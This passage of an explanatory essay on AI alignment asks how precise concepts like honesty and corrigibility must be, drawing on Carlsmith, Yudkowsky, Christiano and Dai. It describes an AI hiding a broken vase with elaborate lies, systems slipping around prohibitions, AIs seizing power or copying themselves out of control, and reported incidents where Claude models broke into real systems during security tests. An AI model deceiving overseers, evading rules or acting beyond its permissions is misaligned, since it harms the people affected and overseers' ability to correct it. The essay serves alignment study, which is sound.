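The risk also depends on whether the search is concentrated in one decision. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions and considers 100 plans for each also considers 100,000 plans in total, but even in the worst case it goes wrong only about ten times. An AI that considers 100,000 plans for every decision goes wrong nearly every time. People would have a reasonable chance of noticing ten odd decisions among 990 good ones, and could then correct the AI.

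Real errors, however, are not random, because similar plans tend to share the same fault. A concept that is right about nearly all familiar plans may therefore be wrong about most plans of some new kind. This makes the error rate in ordinary use a poor guide to the error rate of a more powerful system that can think of new kinds of plan. *Edge instantiation* makes a similar point about an AI whose goal is to make people smile. A weak AI can do this only by pleasing them, so it seems to have learned the right goal until it is powerful enough to produce smiles in another way.

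Designers could instead try to make the concept narrow. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* explains this with numbers. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 don't, the category could be all odd numbers or, more narrowly, only the odd numbers from 3 to 19. An AI that learned a similarly narrow concept of a smile might pursue only smiles attached to human heads. This would rule out the molecular faces, but not smiles produced by drugs or surgery. The AI would also reject some good options that its examples left out.

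### What a concept has to withstand

Carlsmith accepts that boundary cases are a real problem, but thinks Yudkowsky's argument demands too much. A concept only has to withstand the optimisation that a particular system, at a particular level of ability, applies to it, rather than unlimited optimisation. The charity's AI does not need a concept of honesty fit for 100,000 plans if it only ever considers 100. Designers can also reduce the danger by limiting what the system can do, so that some of the worst plans are unavailable to it.

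This reply depends on what people are trying to build. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith grants that an AI would need almost exactly the right values if people let it reshape the whole future and it accepted no correction. Yudkowsky calls such a system a "Sovereign". Carlsmith would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to resist shutdown, seize power, or otherwise go "rogue", so that people can still correct the AIs' smaller mistakes.

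Carlsmith also argues that a concept need not be as precise when it limits a system's actions as when the system tries to maximise it. He compares recognising unfamiliar pictures of cats with producing the most catlike picture possible. An image classifier can reliably recognise cats even though its concept of a cat differs from ours and specially altered pictures that would fool no person can fool it. But when a system tries to produce the most catlike picture, the result depends on exactly which picture the classifier scores highest, and that picture may be very strange.

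Honesty usually works more like recognising cats. An honest accountant rules out the dishonest tax returns and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest return imaginable. Carlsmith adds that even an AI trying to be as honest as possible would not have a reason to seize power just because of that aim. A slight error in its concept of honesty might make it say strange things, but that is much less dangerous than a slight error in a long-term goal, since power is useful for almost any long-term goal.

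A roughly human notion of honesty might therefore be enough. Carlsmith imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If an honest AI would be safe because it refuses to deceive people to gain power, the schmonest one would be safe too, unless it met a situation where the two concepts differed in a dangerous way. Human concepts already differ like this, as when two people, Bob and Sally, agree about honesty in everyday life but disagree about some bizarre hypothetical cases. If we trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, the small difference between their concepts gives us some reason to doubt Bob, but not to expect him to lie.

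The comparison is helpful but probably too favourable to the AI. Bob and Sally are both human and learned the word in similar ways, so their concepts will probably stay close in unfamiliar cases. The CoinRun agent did what its designers wanted throughout training but then ran past the coin. Carlsmith replies that machine-learning systems often behave well outside their training, and that people who treat every failure as a bad sign should treat the successes as good ones. One reader answered that the pessimists' theory already predicts such successes. On that theory, a system that cares only about reward will behave well while people can control it, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do if they couldn't.

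Finally, Carlsmith relies on his point that nobody needs subtle philosophy to recognise the most dangerous acts, such as an AI copying itself out of its developers' control. He would like to see an argument that corrigibility is fragile, meaning that a small change in an AI's decision rules would probably lead it to seize power even if its behaviour in training stayed the same. He says nobody has worked one out in detail. The usual arguments are about the fragility of long-term goals, and he notes that they also seem to imply that slight differences between two people's values would be disastrous if either person's values governed the future.

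### The broken vase

Paul Christiano has suggested a different reason why a rough concept might be enough. He imagines an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. It could tell the owner, or clear up the pieces and say nothing. It could try feebly to hide the damage, for example by putting another object in the vase's place and denying that it knows what happened. Or it could buy an identical vase and support the deception with an elaborate set of lies.

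The owner rates the AI's work. She would rather hear about the vase than not, and a clumsy cover-up would make her angrier still. But she never discovers the perfect replacement, so she gives the AI an excellent rating. Honest confession and elaborate deception therefore both earn high ratings, while the behaviour between them is rated badly. Exactly where the line between informing and deceiving falls doesn't matter much, because any line through the badly rated middle separates the two.

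Christiano applies this to the aim of keeping people informed and in control. He accepts that "in control" is vague, but thinks a human-level understanding of it may be enough even for very capable systems. If people lose a little control, they will usually notice and try to get it back, so an AI cannot easily stay halfway between leaving them in control and overpowering them.

Other researchers were not sure that the gap would hold. The honest and deceptive options are clearly separate when there are only four in order, but a capable AI can vary its behaviour in countless ways, and some series of small changes might lead from honesty to deception without the ratings ever falling. Christiano admitted that he could not describe the space of possible behaviours in a way that showed honesty and deception to be disconnected, and said that anyone who could would probably have solved the problem.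 He offered the gap as an intuition about why corrigibility might be a natural category.

The gap exists only where people notice the intermediate steps. The owner would probably notice an ornament where her vase had been. But Ana, the hospital manager, would have no reason to mark down a slightly slanted summary, or a slightly more slanted one, because every sentence in both would be true. Christiano's argument is therefore more convincing about hiding events than about influencing opinions, where it may matter a great deal exactly where the line is drawn.

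### Ways around a prohibition

Carlsmith's distinction between limiting and maximising is weakest when breaking a rule would help the system achieve another goal. The charity's AI doesn't aim at dishonesty, but if dishonest plans raise more money, its search for ways to raise money will tend to find the ones that its concept of honesty wrongly classes as honest. Researchers call this the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem. When designers forbid a harmful plan, the system may choose a similar one that the prohibition narrowly fails to cover.

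*Edge instantiation* describes a machine that has to fill a cauldron with water. If its score rises with the amount of water, it floods the building. Its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other machines to carry the water. They next give it full marks as soon as the cauldron contains four buckets, but it keeps building machines to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Even if the designers accept any plan with a 99.9% chance, part of the system may still choose among the acceptable plans by some other measure, such as how little disk space they use, and that measure could again favour a plan that floods the building.

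These examples assume a single-minded machine, and today's language models usually understand that nobody wants a flood. But a system can understand what an instruction is meant to achieve without caring about it, just as people who understand tax law often look for the most profitable scheme it doesn't forbid.

Carlsmith regards this as one of the two biggest problems for his approach. The other is how much weight a rule should have. If an AI gives too little weight to honesty, it may decide a lie is worthwhile when enough is at stake. If honesty outweighs everything else, the AI may fixate on the tiny chance that any sentence it writes could count as a lie, which would make it much less useful. Carlsmith prefers a large but limited weight, which designers would have to balance correctly.

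A critical reader of Carlsmith objects that corrigibility was supposed to prevent this conflict between goals and rules. In Carlsmith's version, the AI's planning conflicts with its rules and may override them as the AI becomes more capable. The reader also suspects that training would produce only superficial obedience, because people follow moral rules partly to see themselves as good, and an AI trained to get results may have no similar wish. He would prefer an AI whose main goal is to empower the people it serves, an approach that Harms has developed.

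That would remove the conflict, but the AI would then be trying to maximise empowerment, which would give it a reason to look for boundary cases of the concept. Using the concept as a limit seems safer for now, since designers can reduce the strain on a limit by giving the system modest tasks.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that either form of corrigibility will work. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives three reasons. First, an AI trained to be corrigible is likely to learn a brittle substitute that looks right in training but steers it in a subtly wrong direction. Second, corrigibility conflicts with the habits that make a system good at solving problems, because the kind of thinking that finds a way round a technical obstacle can also find a way round a programmer's safeguard. Third, researchers who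 tried to define corrigibility, even in very simple models, kept running into complications that Yudkowsky and Soares expect to be worse in the real world.

The formal definitions of corrigibility discussed earlier support the third reason, since each permitted what most people would call manipulation. But a concept can be usable without being definable. Nobody has defined "cat" in a way that settles whether Waismann's gigantic creature counts as one, yet people and image classifiers recognise ordinary cats very well.

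The reason based on problem-solving is stronger, and it does not depend on how precise the concept is. A system could understand exactly what it means for people to be in control and still treat their control as an obstacle. Yudkowsky now puts less emphasis on near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he writes that current methods are too poor to produce an AI whose values are almost right.

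### Plain cases in practice

Carlsmith's reliance on plain cases assumes that a system will recognise a plain case when it meets one, and some recent incidents cast doubt on this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models were instructed to find a hidden piece of data and told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Their mistake was therefore partly factual. They could have had an ordinary concept of a break-in and still gone ahead, because breaking into an imaginary company harms nobody.

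But Anthropic also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. The false instructions also do not fully explain this behaviour. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

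Such incidents seem to be rare in Anthropic's records, since a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious as the original four. Nothing suggests that a more precise concept of "unauthorised" would have prevented those four. A system with a good enough concept may still misjudge the facts when judging them correctly would stop it from finishing its task.

### Safe assistants first

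Carlsmith thinks most tasks need only rough concepts, so he proposes that developers first build AIs that do not go rogue and that can help with such tasks. He counts among these tasks experiments on alignment and, more controversially, much of the research that is hard to test by experiment, such as making the case that a new kind of AI is safe to use. Those AIs would then help people with the concepts that need more precision. They might make later systems' concepts more human, or find ways to rely on human thinking directly, perhaps by emulating human brains on computers.

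Developers would also try to increase an AI's abilities only where it had no opportunity to do serious damage, and test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible but not inevitable, because people could use earlier AIs to help check its work and keep training it on the tasks it actually does.

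Wei Dai makes the most thorough criticism of this plan in a comment under Carlsmith's essay. He asks what happens if AIs become better than people at most things but remain poor at philosophy, and thinks it might then be too late to stop. He later noticed that the AIs might realise that they were bad at philosophy and why this was dangerous, and so support a pause. But he expects that they would probably lack this judgement too.

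Dai doubts that developers could correct the weakness through training. People are slow and expensive judges of philosophy, and he does not consider it safe to have a far more capable system optimise for their judgements. As with "say yes", an argument that gets a philosopher's approval may not be a good argument. Public results from using AIs to help people judge other AIs have so far been disappointing, and the approach may be especially difficult in philosophy. An AI might also seem competent while missing an important part of how people do philosophy.

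Dai's last point is about whose philosophy the AIs should learn. Philosophers disagree so much, even within a single tradition, that many of them must be wrong. Developers could impose their own tradition on everyone else, have AIs reproduce the whole range of human views, or look for a compromise. Dai finds none of these acceptable. Carlsmith acknowledges that people might extend the same concept differently even after careful reflection, but treats this as part of the wider question of whom an AI should serve.

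Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more hopeful. It argues that philosophy could advance quickly because it needs no physical experiments, that superintelligent AIs could devise clever ways of producing competent philosophers, and that AIs can presumably imitate whatever gives people philosophical knowledge. These are good reasons to expect that AIs could become able philosophers, but they are less helpful with Dai's worry about how anyone would tell. Experiments are the usual way of catching mistakes, and Carlsmith himself says that ethics never provides that kind of feedback. The language models that listed moral considerations well but gave unstable verdicts are a mild example of what Dai fears.

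Handing the hard concepts to better AIs could fail even if those AIs are good at philosophy, because they must also be willing to help, and people must be able to explain what help they want. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests that a philosophically competent AI might be uncertain about its own values and want to keep its options open, instead of simply serving people. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that people would struggle to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to obey.

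Even so, Carlsmith's order seems better than trying to settle every concept in advance. People have never managed that, and they would learn a lot from watching how moderately capable systems extend a concept. The plan works as long as the first assistants do not need one of the difficult concepts. Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation, which the assistants would probably need to understand from the start.

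This is a large exception, since nearly every assistant has to talk to somebody. How much it matters depends on the task. A researcher can safely accept a mathematical proof that a program has checked, even if the AI that wrote it could predict her every reaction, but she has no such check for advice about what counts as manipulation. So the plan is most dependable for work that people can verify without trusting the assistant, and least dependable for the concepts the assistants are supposed to help clarify later.

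One of Carlsmith's suggestions would reduce this dependence. He wants researchers to collect good examples of people working out how a concept applies to a new case when they meet it, particularly cases of possible manipulation, and to train AIs on these examples. It would be sensible to start soon, while the people supplying the examples can still form their views without advice from a system that can predict what they will say.
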